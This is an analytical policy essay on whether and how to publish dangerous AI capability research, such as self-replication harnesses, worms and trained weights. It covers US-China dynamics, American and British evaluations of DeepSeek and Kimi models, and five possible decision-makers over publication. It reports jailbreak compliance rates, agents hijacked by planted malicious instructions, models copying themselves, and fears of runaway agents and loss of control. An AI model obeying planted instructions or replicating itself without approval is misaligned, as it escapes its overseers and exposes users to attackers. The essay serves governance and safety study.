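Suppose each government chooses whether to restrict or allow the publication of powerful harnesses for open-weight models. A country that allows it gains 3 points from better defences, scientific credit and wider use of its models. For each harness that becomes public, each country loses 2 points through ordinary misuse, because attackers anywhere can download it. If the harness might also contribute to a loss of control, each country loses 4 points instead of 2. These numbers are invented. Each cell of the table lists the result for the United States first, then the result for China.

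| Situation | Both restrict | Only the US allows | Only China allows | Both allow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different harnesses, ordinary misuse | 0, 0 | +1, −2 | −2, +1 | −1, −1 |
| Same harness, ordinary misuse | 0, 0 | +1, −2 | −2, +1 | +1, +1 |
| Different harnesses, loss of control feared | 0, 0 | −1, −4 | −4, −1 | −5, −5 |
| Same harness, loss of control feared | 0, 0 | −1, −4 | −4, −1 | −1, −1 |

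One country's restraint prevents no attacks if researchers in both countries have built the same harness and the other country lets its researchers publish it. In that case, the United States would give up 3 points with no benefit by withholding the harness.

If the harnesses differ, restraint by one side still helps, because each harness kept private spares both countries some harm. But with ordinary misuse, the country that holds back gives up 3 points to avoid losing 2. This creates a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by allowing publication whatever the other does, and both end up at −1 when they could have had 0.

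Fear of losing control changes both results. With different harnesses, a country that publishes now gains 3 points but loses 4, so each government should restrict publication even if the other doesn't, and neither needs a treaty. With the same harness, each should restrict it only if it expects the other to do so. An agreement is most useful in this case, because neither side gains by breaking it as long as it trusts the other to comply.

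Both governments have to fear the harm, however, for both to restrict publication. If China puts the harm from each harness at 4 points and the United States puts it at 2, and the harnesses differ, China will restrict and the United States will publish. By their own estimates, the United States then gains 1 point and China loses 4.

Xi sounds more worried about AI than Trump does. Xi has called repeatedly for keeping AI under human control. Trump called fears of AI a hoax in September 2026, and hours before meeting Xi that month he posted that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is", as Stan (2026) reported in *‘Always under human control’*. But speeches and posts are weak evidence of what officials privately believe. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University said in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe,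 but that they value AI so much for competition that it is very difficult for them to take aggressive action together.

An agreement to restrict publication is easier to police than most arms control agreements, because a government will soon notice a harness on a public website, though it may never discover one that a rival keeps secret. By then the harness cannot be withdrawn, so the government can only retaliate or stop cooperating.

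The table also treats each country as a single decision-maker and leaves out everyone else. But individual teams choose what to release, and some work in neither country. The Toronto-led team, for example, could have published its worm regardless of any agreement between the United States and China.

### American tests of Chinese models

Trust between the two countries depends partly on how each learns about the other's models. In September 2025, the American testing centre CAISI published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models (R1, an updated R1 and V3.1). It compared them with four American models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, on 19 benchmarks. CAISI ran the weights on its own servers, so it didn't need DeepSeek's cooperation.

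DeepSeek's updated R1 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreaking method, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on R1 were on average 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions that outsiders had planted in their tasks. The best American model solved over 20% more of the software engineering and computer security tasks than DeepSeek's best model.

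The first result is of little use for judging the risk from determined attackers, who can train the refusals out of any open-weight model. The second matters more for ordinary users, because an honest company might install DeepSeek's model and then lose control of its agent to an outsider.

CAISI also reported that DeepSeek's models repeated Chinese Communist Party narratives more often than American models did, and that one American model cost less for similar performance. Neither finding concerns a dangerous capability. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, presented the evaluation as proof of American superiority and warned against relying on foreign AI. His department houses CAISI, promotes American exports and restricts chip sales to China, so it has an interest in how Chinese models score.

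It is therefore fair to object that a rival's commercial or political aims can influence which questions evaluators choose and how they publicize the results. Those aims are a poor reason to dismiss the scores, because DeepSeek's weights are public and anyone with the hardware can test whether the model behaves as CAISI reported. But even if every score is accurate, the choice of what to measure can still mislead readers.

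### The joint assessment of Kimi K3

CAISI, the American institute, and its British counterpart jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026. They published their assessment six days after Xi said in Shanghai that AI should be a "symphony of international cooperation" and not one country's solo. The United States and China spent that week arguing about whose models other countries should use, according to Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026).

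UK AISI and CAISI used two main tests. In the first, models had to build working attacks from 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser, with credit for partial progress. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. The second was the 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 completed six fewer steps than Kimi K3 on average. The two best closed models completed the whole attack in six and seven of ten attempts, while Kimi K3 did so in one.

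One success in ten attempts is compatible with a true rate from under 1% to about 45%, so the test shows that Kimi K3 can complete the attack but not how reliably. The institutes ran only some of their tests because of how the model was hosted. They based the model's overall cyber score on the browser test alone, so they gave the score a wider margin of error. They also acknowledged that the simulated network had no active defenders and contained a deliberate path for the attacker.

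The testers' comparison of abilities was reasonably fair to Moonshot. They switched off the American models' external safeguards so refusals would not lower those models' scores. This made their finding on safeguards less useful. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks, but the testers could not tell how the public versions of the American models would have responded.

British participation makes the results harder to dismiss as American marketing, but it doesn't make the test neutral. Britain is an American ally, and its institute relies on American companies for early access to their models. Those companies also benefit from a finding that a Chinese model is both weaker and less guarded. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* raised the possibility that distillation explained the gap in scores, but a test score can't show how a developer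 trained a model.

### Chinese tests of American models

Chinese researchers also test American models, though less officially. In its first self-replication study, the Fudan team had Meta's Llama copy itself, and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory included Claude models in its experiments. Concordia AI runs a public platform that compares the risks of models from Chinese, American and European developers. As far as is known, the Chinese government has not published an assessment of an American model comparable to CAISI's work on DeepSeek.

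The two countries also have unequal access to each other's models. An American institute can download a Chinese open-weight model, retrain it and examine its inner workings, while a Chinese institute can only send questions to a closed American model, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic offers its services in mainland China. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were American and unreleased, so Chinese defenders could not test them beforehand. Openness has therefore made Chinese models easier to criticise, which gives Beijing reason to doubt that more openness will earn it more trust.

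### What the leaders agreed in 2026

Trump and Xi first discussed AI guardrails in Beijing in May. They signed nothing on the subject, according to *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026). A Fudan University commentary (2026) was more hopeful, seeing long-term promise in cooperation and a more practical framework for talks.

The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, met on September 20 and made more specific plans. Bessent said they had agreed on a formal dialogue and an emergency line for AI safety incidents. He also said the two sides should reach a common understanding of the risks from runaway agents and non-state actors, according to 信報's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*. Both risks are relevant to self-replication, because a model that spreads by itself would be a runaway agent, and criminals could start one deliberately.

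The formal outcome of Xi's visit to Washington later that week was much shorter. The White House announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, with the next exchange due by November, and "a bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The Chinese text, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), contains the same two commitments but uses "AI" throughout, although the White House said both leaders had agreed to the new name.

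Neither text mentions open-weight models, publication or the exchange of research. Stan (2026) pointed out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House did not define "incident". According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), the governments had still not said publicly by mid-November who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert.

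The missing definition is a particular problem for open-weight models. Bessent wanted each side to be able to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving its models. But if a criminal in a third country used a downloaded Kimi model to attack a hospital, Moonshot would not see the attack, and the Chinese government might not know about it. The victim's country would probably find out first. Under a useful rule, the government that discovers an incident would therefore report it, whoever made the model.

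It is also unclear whether a research finding could count as an incident. A model that copies itself across a laboratory's isolated network has harmed nobody, so officials would probably not call it one. Yet a private warning between governments would be most useful at that stage, before the harness became public or anyone used it.

The governments also disagree about how far such talks should go. Michael Kratsios, the head of the White House science office, welcomed dialogue but said it must not "drift toward global governance". Two days after the joint outcomes appeared, China's foreign ministry offered to keep talking to Washington but repeated that the United Nations should play the central role in governing AI, according to Xinhua.

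The Associated Press found no major breakthroughs in the September outcomes, but analysts it interviewed thought the working-level contacts might keep problems from escalating (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). Kelly, Mishra and Murphy argue in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that the two governments need a habit of talking before an emergency occurs. This is sensible, because an official who gets an alarming message from an unfamiliar rival may well suspect a trick.

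#### What has happened since September

On November 10 Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The September texts don't mention such an exchange. If it happened, it would be the closest the governments have come to cooperating on dangerous capability research. It could range from swapping public reports to comparing elicitation methods, which testers usually keep confidential.

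Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military action that uses AI. The official Chinese summary, published by the state broadcaster CCTV, does not mention military decisions. According to the summary, Xi said the two countries should communicate more, guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. By late November, neither government had explained how the military pledge would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

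A pledge about military decisions would not affect a university's harness or a criminal's worm. By early December, neither government had announced that the incident channel was operating or published an account of the November dialogue. The leaders are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

The two countries kept competing during these talks. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened limits on Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent said American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. The Chinese government could reasonably wonder whether a shared testing standard would make such models safer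 or just give the United States better grounds for restricting them.

### What scientists have agreed

Scientists from the two countries have written more about self-replication than their governments have. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings that began in 2023, bring together leading Chinese and Western researchers. At the Beijing meeting in March 2024, participants including Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao proposed several red lines. One ruled out any AI system with the ability to replicate or upgrade itself unless people expressly approve and help.

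Under this wording, a model crosses the red line by having the ability, even if it never uses it. On a strict reading, the open-weight models that Fudan tested nine months later had crossed it, because they copied themselves without help. The researchers arguably approved the copying by ordering it, but a model that copies itself when told to also has the technical ability to do so without approval. Developers have continued to release more capable models, and the participants who proposed the red line had no power to enforce it.

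The Singapore Consensus avoids this problem by setting priorities for research rather than limits on models. Its 2026 edition covers replication tests, and both editions had contributors from Chinese and American institutions. The 2025 edition warns about sharing elicitation methods, which suggests that the two governments may find Bessent's exchange of testing practices harder than it sounds.

The United Nations offers a broader forum. In August 2025 the General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Its 40 members, who include American and Chinese scientists, serve as individuals rather than as government representatives. The panel's job is to summarize existing research on AI's risks and benefits each year, without giving policy instructions. Its scope excludes military uses, and its founding resolution doesn't mention self-replication.

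That mandate would allow the panel to compare the Fudan, Palisade and Toronto-led experiments and tell governments how much they prove, but it gives the panel no authority over what researchers publish. The American government has shown little support for the panel and voted against its list of members in February 2026. A panel report on replication might therefore have more influence in Beijing than in Washington, although neither government would have to act on it.

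### Could Americans and Chinese test a model together?

Suppose an American university and Fudan want to jointly measure how well a new Qwen model copies itself. They can exchange scores without any legal problem, but sharing an unpublished harness is much harder.

If the harness breaks into computers, the Americans may need an export licence to send it to China. The licence exception for security researchers is narrower for Chinese recipients than for those in friendly countries. China's vulnerability regulation and its draft export catalogue could also stop the Chinese team from sharing unpatched flaws or attack tools with the Americans.

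Open weights could avoid most of these obstacles. The two teams could publish a harmless set of tasks, download the same weight file and run it on their own machines. They would then compare scores, failures and the hours spent on elicitation. Each side could use its own private harness and report only how much the harness improved the result. If Fudan's scores were much higher, the Americans would learn that they had underestimated the model, but not how to reproduce the result.

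A team in a third country, such as Singapore, could repeat the test to check both results. This arrangement would also ease much of the suspicion about evaluations by a rival country, because a Chinese laboratory would have tested the Chinese model on the same tasks.

Funding rules might still prevent it. The two governments renewed their 1979 science agreement in December 2024, but limited it to basic research and left out critical and emerging technologies such as AI. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a defence bill containing the SAFE Research Act, which would have denied federal science funding to researchers who collaborated with institutions linked to "foreign adversaries". Congress dropped the measure from the final law. The life-science policy of July 2026 already bans funding for countries and entities of concern.

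If Congress extended such a ban to AI, Fudan could still run its tests, because they are cheap and don't depend on American grants. The American team would have to stop working with its partner or lose its funding.

### What happened when biologists cut ties

The best-documented case in biology is the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which received NIH money through an American nonprofit, EcoHealth Alliance, for research on bat coronaviruses. NIH terminated the grant in April 2020, then reinstated and suspended it. In 2021 and 2022 the agency asked for the institute's laboratory notebooks and original electronic files but never received them. In 2023 the health department barred the institute from federal funding for ten years.

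Research on bat coronaviruses continued in China. In February 2025, a team led by Shi Zhengli, long the Wuhan institute's best-known coronavirus researcher, reported in the journal *Cell* that a bat virus can enter human cells through the same receptor as the Covid-19 virus. Foreign scientists learned of the work because the team chose to publish it.

The funding ban may still have prevented some experiments that needed American money, but nobody can count experiments that never happened. Even under the grant, NIH did not have a clear view of the work. EcoHealth submitted one progress report almost two years late, and it described an experiment in which mice became sicker with a modified coronavirus than with the original. But the grant gave officials a right to ask for the records. After they cut off the money, they had little left to offer or withhold in return for them.

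The United States had also reduced its public health presence in China before the pandemic. Reuters reported in 2020 that the CDC's staff there had fallen from about 47 to 14 in the preceding years, and that an American who trained Chinese field epidemiologists had left in July 2019. No one can say whether the departed staff would have learned of the outbreak sooner, but they would at least have had colleagues to call.

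These cases suggest that cutting ties reduces knowledge of foreign research more reliably than it reduces the risk. The evidence is thin and comes mostly from one exceptionally disputed laboratory, but the argument is stronger for AI evaluations. A foreign funder has some influence over coronavirus research because it needs years of funding, but almost none over a replication test, which is cheap to run. An American funding ban would hardly slow such tests in China, but it could mean that American researchers learn the results no sooner than everyone else.

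## Who should decide, and how would each rule treat actual cases?

At least five arrangements could settle whether a dangerous capability paper becomes public. The authors could decide alone, or only with the agreement of their university or funder. A government office could license publication, as the Dutch did with Fouchier's flu paper. A national AI institute could receive the full results and agree with the authors on a public version. Governments could also promise to warn each other before a paper appears, whoever approves it at home.

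Four cases bring out the differences:

1. A team publishes the rates at which a public model copied itself, as Fudan did.
2. A team publishes a powerful harness, with transcripts of successful attacks.
3. A team releases weights that it has trained to replicate better. No known study has done this.
4. An American university and Fudan test a Chinese open-weight model before its release. Eight days before the weights are due, they find that it can break into servers and copy itself.

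Eight days is realistic, since Moonshot left only eleven between launching Kimi K3 and the date it had set for releasing the weights.

### The authors alone

Most replication studies appeared under this rule, and it is the fastest. The best reason to keep it comes from Casper and colleagues, who argue that a rigorous science of managing open-weight risks depends on openness about research, methods and evaluations as well as weights. An outside approver could slow that science or block a result because it was embarrassing. Wasil and colleagues also address their recommendations to the laboratories, which would write their own publication policies.

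The main objection is that the least cautious team decides for everyone, since a single release is enough to make the work public. Authors also rarely submit to other checks. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) examined ten papers, three of them on safety evaluation and attempts to make models misbehave. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external team's attempt to break its central claim. Only one person coded the papers, and with a sample of ten, the true share citing such a check could be as high as 28%, which would still leave most papers without one.

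### The institution, the funder or the conference

Navaie also proposes a review committee so that outsiders can trace and contest decisions to withhold material, which authors now make informally. The committee has at least three members: the lead researcher, a safety reviewer with no connection to the study, and an outside expert in the subject. To withhold something, they must sign a form stating who could misuse it, how likely and how harmful that would be, whether redaction or restricted access would help, how much to release now, and when to reconsider. A public log records the kinds of material withheld and the members' names. Critics can appeal to a second committee, at least half of whose members must be new.

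As written, this would be a good check on secrecy but would do little to limit publication, because the committee meets only when a team wants to withhold something. A team that wants to post its whole harness never has to convene it. A university worried about rash releases would need to add another trigger, such as any plan to publish a harness that breaks into computers.

*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) would have authors release their material if they could do so safely. Otherwise, a confidential panel at the conference would examine it. If no panel could examine it, the paper would carry a label limiting its claims. The panel would catch unsupported claims, but many papers would already be on a preprint server by the time it reviewed them.

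The Nuclear Threat Initiative's (NTI's) *Guidance for Assessing Biosecurity and Biosafety Risks* helps funders screen biology proposals, but it would not cover an AI replication study. Its first question is whether a project is entirely computational. If so, the funder has to use other guidelines, because NTI's own guidelines for such work are still under development.

The best argument for a committee, as for Germany's ethics committees in biology, is that it can meet while the experiment is still running. But a committee has no power over people outside its institution, and replication tests cost so little that a team can run them without a funder. A university may also care more about its reputation than public safety, which could make it too strict or too lenient.

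### A state licence

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists compulsory review before publication among 28 ways to check compliance with an international halt to work on superintelligence. Organisations doing research close to the banned kind would submit their results to inspectors, who might use automated classifiers to save time. Scher cites two American precedents, the Atomic Energy Act and the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951. The second lets the government forbid publication of patent applications that affect national security. The inspectors would look for research that advances AI, so a licence for replication studies would extend the idea to work that mainly measures or misuses existing models.

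Licensing can stop a release even if the authors, their employer and their funder all favour it, and it can cover privately funded research. That is a serious advantage for weights trained to spread, because nobody can recall them once they are released.

In the United States, the main objection is constitutional. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) concludes that classifying AI research would be a classic prior restraint. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects algorithms but not weights. A licensing requirement for trained weights might therefore survive a court challenge even though one for papers would not. However, Mark and Scher also treat limits on releasing open models as a prior restraint.

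A practical objection also applies in every country. Scher guesses that criminal penalties would cut effort on frontier research to 1–10% of its earlier level, because most people and companies obey the law. If replication research responded in the same way, honest testers would stop, while criminals, who were never going to publish, would carry on. Officials would also struggle to find unlicensed work. Scher cites research by Barnett suggesting that about half the innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 needed less computing capacity than eight leading GPUs provide. No known method can reliably detect clusters that small, and the Toronto-led team's worm used a model that fits on one GPU.

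Scher also warns that governments could use such powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. China's 2020 order on Covid-19 papers makes that fear reasonable.

### A national AI institute

The nearest published proposal is American. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) proposes that Congress appoint a coordinator to receive reports of dangerous abilities and pass the important ones to agencies that can act on them. This is meant to give defenders as much time as possible before the public learns of an ability. Independent researchers are among those who might report, and autonomous replication is among the abilities covered. In one example, which involves an improved open-source tool for biological design, governments would follow progress and develop countermeasures gradually.

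This coordinator distributes reports. Agreeing on a public version with the authors would be an additional job, and no published proposal seems to give it to an institute. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a paper on evaluators working inside AI companies, describes a summary report that could serve as a minimum. It would cover the scope, main findings, access and limitations, and the evaluators could say whether any redactions matter to their conclusions. Announcing only that a review took place would provide very little accountability.

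Unlike the other deciders, an institute could confirm the count of working copies itself and warn software companies or hospitals before the paper appeared.

In *An Early Warning System For AI-Powered Threats To National Security*, Kraprayoon, O'Brien and Ee propose that the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control office, coordinate the system. In the version published by the Federation of American Scientists, they worry that an independent researcher might post details of a dangerous hacking ability, or that a company might stay silent to protect trade secrets or avoid liability. They also acknowledge that the bureau lacks the resources to coordinate the system. A worse problem is that the bureau enforces the rules under which the department made Anthropic withdraw two models in June 2026. Researchers may hesitate to send a finding to an office that could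 respond by restricting their work. CAISI is in the same department, but it tests models and doesn't license them.

CAISI would need to grow. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* calls the government's present capacity insufficient and proposes an enlarged centre with its own high-security computers. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, points out that a few companies hold most of the technical expertise, and expects voluntary sharing with the government to get harder as its costs rise. The main objection to the institute rule is that an agency that depends on developers for staff, knowledge and early access may be slow to publish findings that embarrass them.

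An institute could also receive more reports than it can handle. Many experts whom O'Brien and colleagues interviewed thought existing definitions of dangerous abilities were too vague, and a company that fears liability will report everything. Even for self-replication, the institute would need a threshold, because many public models can already pass the simplest tests.

### Notice between governments

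No published proposal appears to call for governments to notify each other before a research paper is published. The closest known proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), under which the United States and China would notify each other of major training runs and deployments above agreed thresholds. *The Closing Window* (2026) suggests that they exchange the locations of major data centres and updates on the abilities of their internal models. It argues that this would help each government prepare to verify a later agreement and judge whether its rival was close to building something catastrophic. IFP, another Washington think tank, recommends using the existing dialogue to write joint guidelines on rapid growth in AI capabilities.

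These reasons apply fairly well to papers. A warning takes little effort, gives the other country's defenders a head start and shows some good faith. It also avoids the argument over censorship, because neither government gets a veto over the other's researchers.

The lack of a veto is also the rule's weakness, because giving notice doesn't stop publication. A government can give notice only of papers it knows about, so some domestic rule must first bring the paper to its attention. The recipient might also use the warning to mount an attack, particularly if it included the method. A sensible notice would name the model, the ability and the planned publication date, but leave out how the researchers elicited the ability.

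The two governments may not yet care equally about the subject. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025) found some concern about self-replication in Chinese documents but much wider discussion of it in the United States. The *Qiushi* essay and Xi's remarks on loss of control suggest that the difference has narrowed. The two countries plan an alert channel for serious incidents, but they would probably not use it to give notice of a paper.

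### The four cases under each rule

The table gives the most likely outcome in each case, assuming that the people in charge act competently and in good faith.

| Who decides | Scores for a released model | Full harness with transcripts | Weights trained to replicate | Joint study before release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authors alone | Public at once | Depends on the team | Depends on the team | Authors warn the developer, if they choose |
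| Institution or funder | Public after a brief check | Redacted transcripts public, harness for vetted researchers | Private | Two committees, which may disagree or meet too late |
| State licence | Public, if the law exempts scores | Refused or delayed, with a likely court challenge in the US | Refused | The teams may not get permission to share results in time |
| National institute | Public, perhaps with a confirmed count | Scores and redacted transcripts public, harness for defenders | Private, with outside tests under supervision | Developer and defenders get a warning, if both countries have a suitable body |
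| Notice between governments | Public, and notice adds almost nothing | As domestic rules allow, after a warning | As domestic rules allow, after a warning | Both governments know before the release |

Scores are the easiest case, and delaying their publication brings little benefit. A badly drafted licence requirement could still apply to them, because an official might call a score an information hazard.

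If authors decide whether to publish the harness, the outcome is unpredictable, since Palisade and the Toronto-led team made opposite choices. A committee and an institute would probably reach similar decisions, but an institute could check that the harness works as claimed and is more likely to know which companies need a copy.

Any competent reviewer would keep the trained weights private, so the difficulty is deciding what to do with them afterwards. Navaie's scheme lets authors share weights with vetted researchers, or release them once the risk has fallen. Sending out copies of a model trained to spread seems unwise, but outside researchers could run their tests on the team's machines. Later release is safer if the team waits until ordinary public models can copy themselves equally well, though by then the weights will have lost much of their scientific interest. Having governments notify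 each other works worst here, because the notified government would learn that a dangerous file was coming but have no power to stop it.

#### Eight days before the release

The joint study is the hardest case because the useful decision is whether to postpone the release, and only the developer or its government can make that decision. Under author discretion, the researchers could call the developer the same afternoon, which may be the best first step under any rule. But if the developer went ahead with the release, the researchers would have to choose between publishing a warning and keeping quiet, and a contract that gave them early access might forbid them to publish.

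If each university's committee decided separately, the American one might approve a public warning while Fudan's rejected it. Licensing could be worse, because both countries' rules already limit what the two teams may send each other. Neither government is likely to answer within eight days, so the weights could be released before the two teams had compared their evidence.

An institute could repeat the test over a weekend and ask the developer to wait. The American researchers would go to CAISI, but it is less clear which Chinese body their colleagues would go to, and CAISI has no authority over a Chinese company. If the American government passed the finding to Beijing, Chinese officials could order a delay. This is the one case where notice between governments can do something that no domestic rule can. But Beijing might conclude that joint testing gives Washington early knowledge of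 Chinese models and forbid the researchers' next study.

### What a 90-day review costs

The American biology policy of July 2026 gives its review body 90 days, and computer security researchers commonly allow a vendor the same period. Suppose a laboratory discovers a dangerous ability in its best closed model. On AISI's estimate for cyber abilities, open-weight models will catch up four to seven months later, and defenders have until then to prepare. A 90-day review lasts about three months:

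3 ÷ 4 = 75%  
3 ÷ 7 = 43%

If defenders heard nothing until the review ended, they would lose 43% to 75% of their time and have one to four months left.

Other estimates of the lead give different results. Barry puts it at six to seven months in cyber ability, of which the review would take 43% to 50%. *How far behind are open models?* found a lead of eight to ten months on private benchmarks, which would reduce the share to 30% to 38%. But on Raschka's measure, the best open-weight model was only 93 days behind on December 3, so the review would take all but three days of the lead.

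Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open models trail closed ones by about 4.4 months in the length of task they can complete. A 90-day review would take up 68% of that lead. The report also found that task length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both trends held, the lead would fall below 90 days in about three and a half months. Mozilla campaigns for open AI, and short trends often don't last, but a review period fixed in law could soon be longer than the lead it was meant to fit.

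The delay has the opposite effect on a harness. If publishing a harness immediately would give attackers access four to seven months earlier, publishing it after 90 days would give them access only one to four months earlier. A single deadline for the whole paper is therefore a mistake. An institute could warn defenders and clear the scores for publication within days, then use the full 90 days for the harness.

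Early warnings of that kind are feasible. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes that AI providers notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident. American nuclear plants already have to report incidents within one to 24 hours, depending on severity. A first notice can be a short form because the sender is not requesting a decision.

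### Speed, reach, independence and small groups

| Who decides | Speed | Reach over private and foreign work | Independence from developers | Effect on small groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authors alone | Hours | Everyone, but with no outside check | Weak when the authors work for a developer | No burden |
| Institution or funder | Days or weeks, if a committee exists | Misses self-funded teams and other countries | Good at most universities, weaker in companies | Hard for anyone without an institution |
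| State licence | Days to months | Covers private work at home, but little abroad | Fairly good, though large firms can lobby | Heaviest burden |
| National institute | Days for scores, longer for a harness | Covers private work only if reporting is compulsory, and foreign work by consent | Depends on its budget and staff | Light, if the service is free |
| Notice between governments | About a day | Only the countries that agree | Good, once a government has the finding | Light, if officials do the paperwork |

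The speeds for committees and institutes are guesses, because no country has run either system for AI papers. Government reviews of biology research have taken anywhere from three days, for Fouchier's licence, to about six months, for the American committee that considered the weakened Covid-19 virus.

Every rule would have little force abroad. A strict American licence would not bind the Toronto-led team, and a Canadian institute could not make Palisade submit its results. A single country can at best offer foreign researchers something they want, such as respected confirmation of their scores or free time on a secure test network. An institute could offer both, whereas a licensing office can only grant permission.

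Independence is hardest to secure inside companies. Navaie would let a company's own safety team replace the outside expert when the necessary knowledge is proprietary, but would still require a named external reviewer for claims that a method reduces catastrophic risk. That requirement should also apply when a company tests a competitor's model, as Anthropic did with GLM-5.3.

### Who counts as a qualified publisher?

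Most of these rules would treat some people as more trustworthy than others. The Frontier Model Forum would share sensitive biology results with "trusted members of the research community", but gives no test for who qualifies. In practice, the easiest test to apply is where someone works. China's Biosecurity Law similarly reserves riskier biotechnology research for established organisations.

That test is reasonable for a laboratory that holds dangerous viruses but not for research that one person can do with a GPU. Hintze alone wrote the paper on self-replicating language models. METR and Palisade are nonprofits, so a list of approved universities and large developers would have excluded both. It would have included Anthropic, which competes with some of the companies whose models it tests.

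High costs can exclude researchers even without a formal rule. *Frontier Lag* warns that if grants don't pay for access to closed models, a few rich laboratories with close ties to industry could come to dominate academic evaluation. Teams with little money can still do serious work on open-weight models, but they couldn't if a licence required a lawyer, a security officer and a secure building.

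National credentials would favour rich countries as well, because few governments have an institute able to review a replication study. Yet people everywhere use open-weight models. Mozilla describes farmers in East Africa who photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model that runs offline on the phone. A researcher in Nairobi should be able to publish a test of such a model without finding a sponsor in London or Washington.

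Attaching the conditions to the material would be fairer. Anyone could publish scores if they described the test well enough for others to judge it. A team could publish a harness that breaks into computers only if it showed that it had contained its experiments, obtained an outside check and named a person responsible for the decision. Nobody could release weights trained to spread, whatever their credentials. Navaie's code similarly sets stricter requirements for claims that could affect decisions to deploy a model than for exploratory work. It also requires authors to disclose privileged access to models, data or computing power, which would help readers allow for a large company's advantages.

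Small teams would still need somewhere to get the outside check. An institute could take applications from any country, publish its criteria, give reasons for refusals and accept checks done by trustworthy counterparts elsewhere. Navaie's appeal procedure would help, because an institute that wrongly turned away an unknown researcher would have to defend its decision to new reviewers.

Receiving a withheld harness should require stricter vetting than publishing one. A researcher who built the harness will still have the dangerous material if refused permission to publish, while someone who asks for a copy may be getting the ability for the first time. An institute therefore has good reason to check recipients' identity, security and purpose, even if that slows access for honest people. It should offer supervised tests on its own machines to those it can't vet, so that a researcher without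 a famous employer can still check the result.
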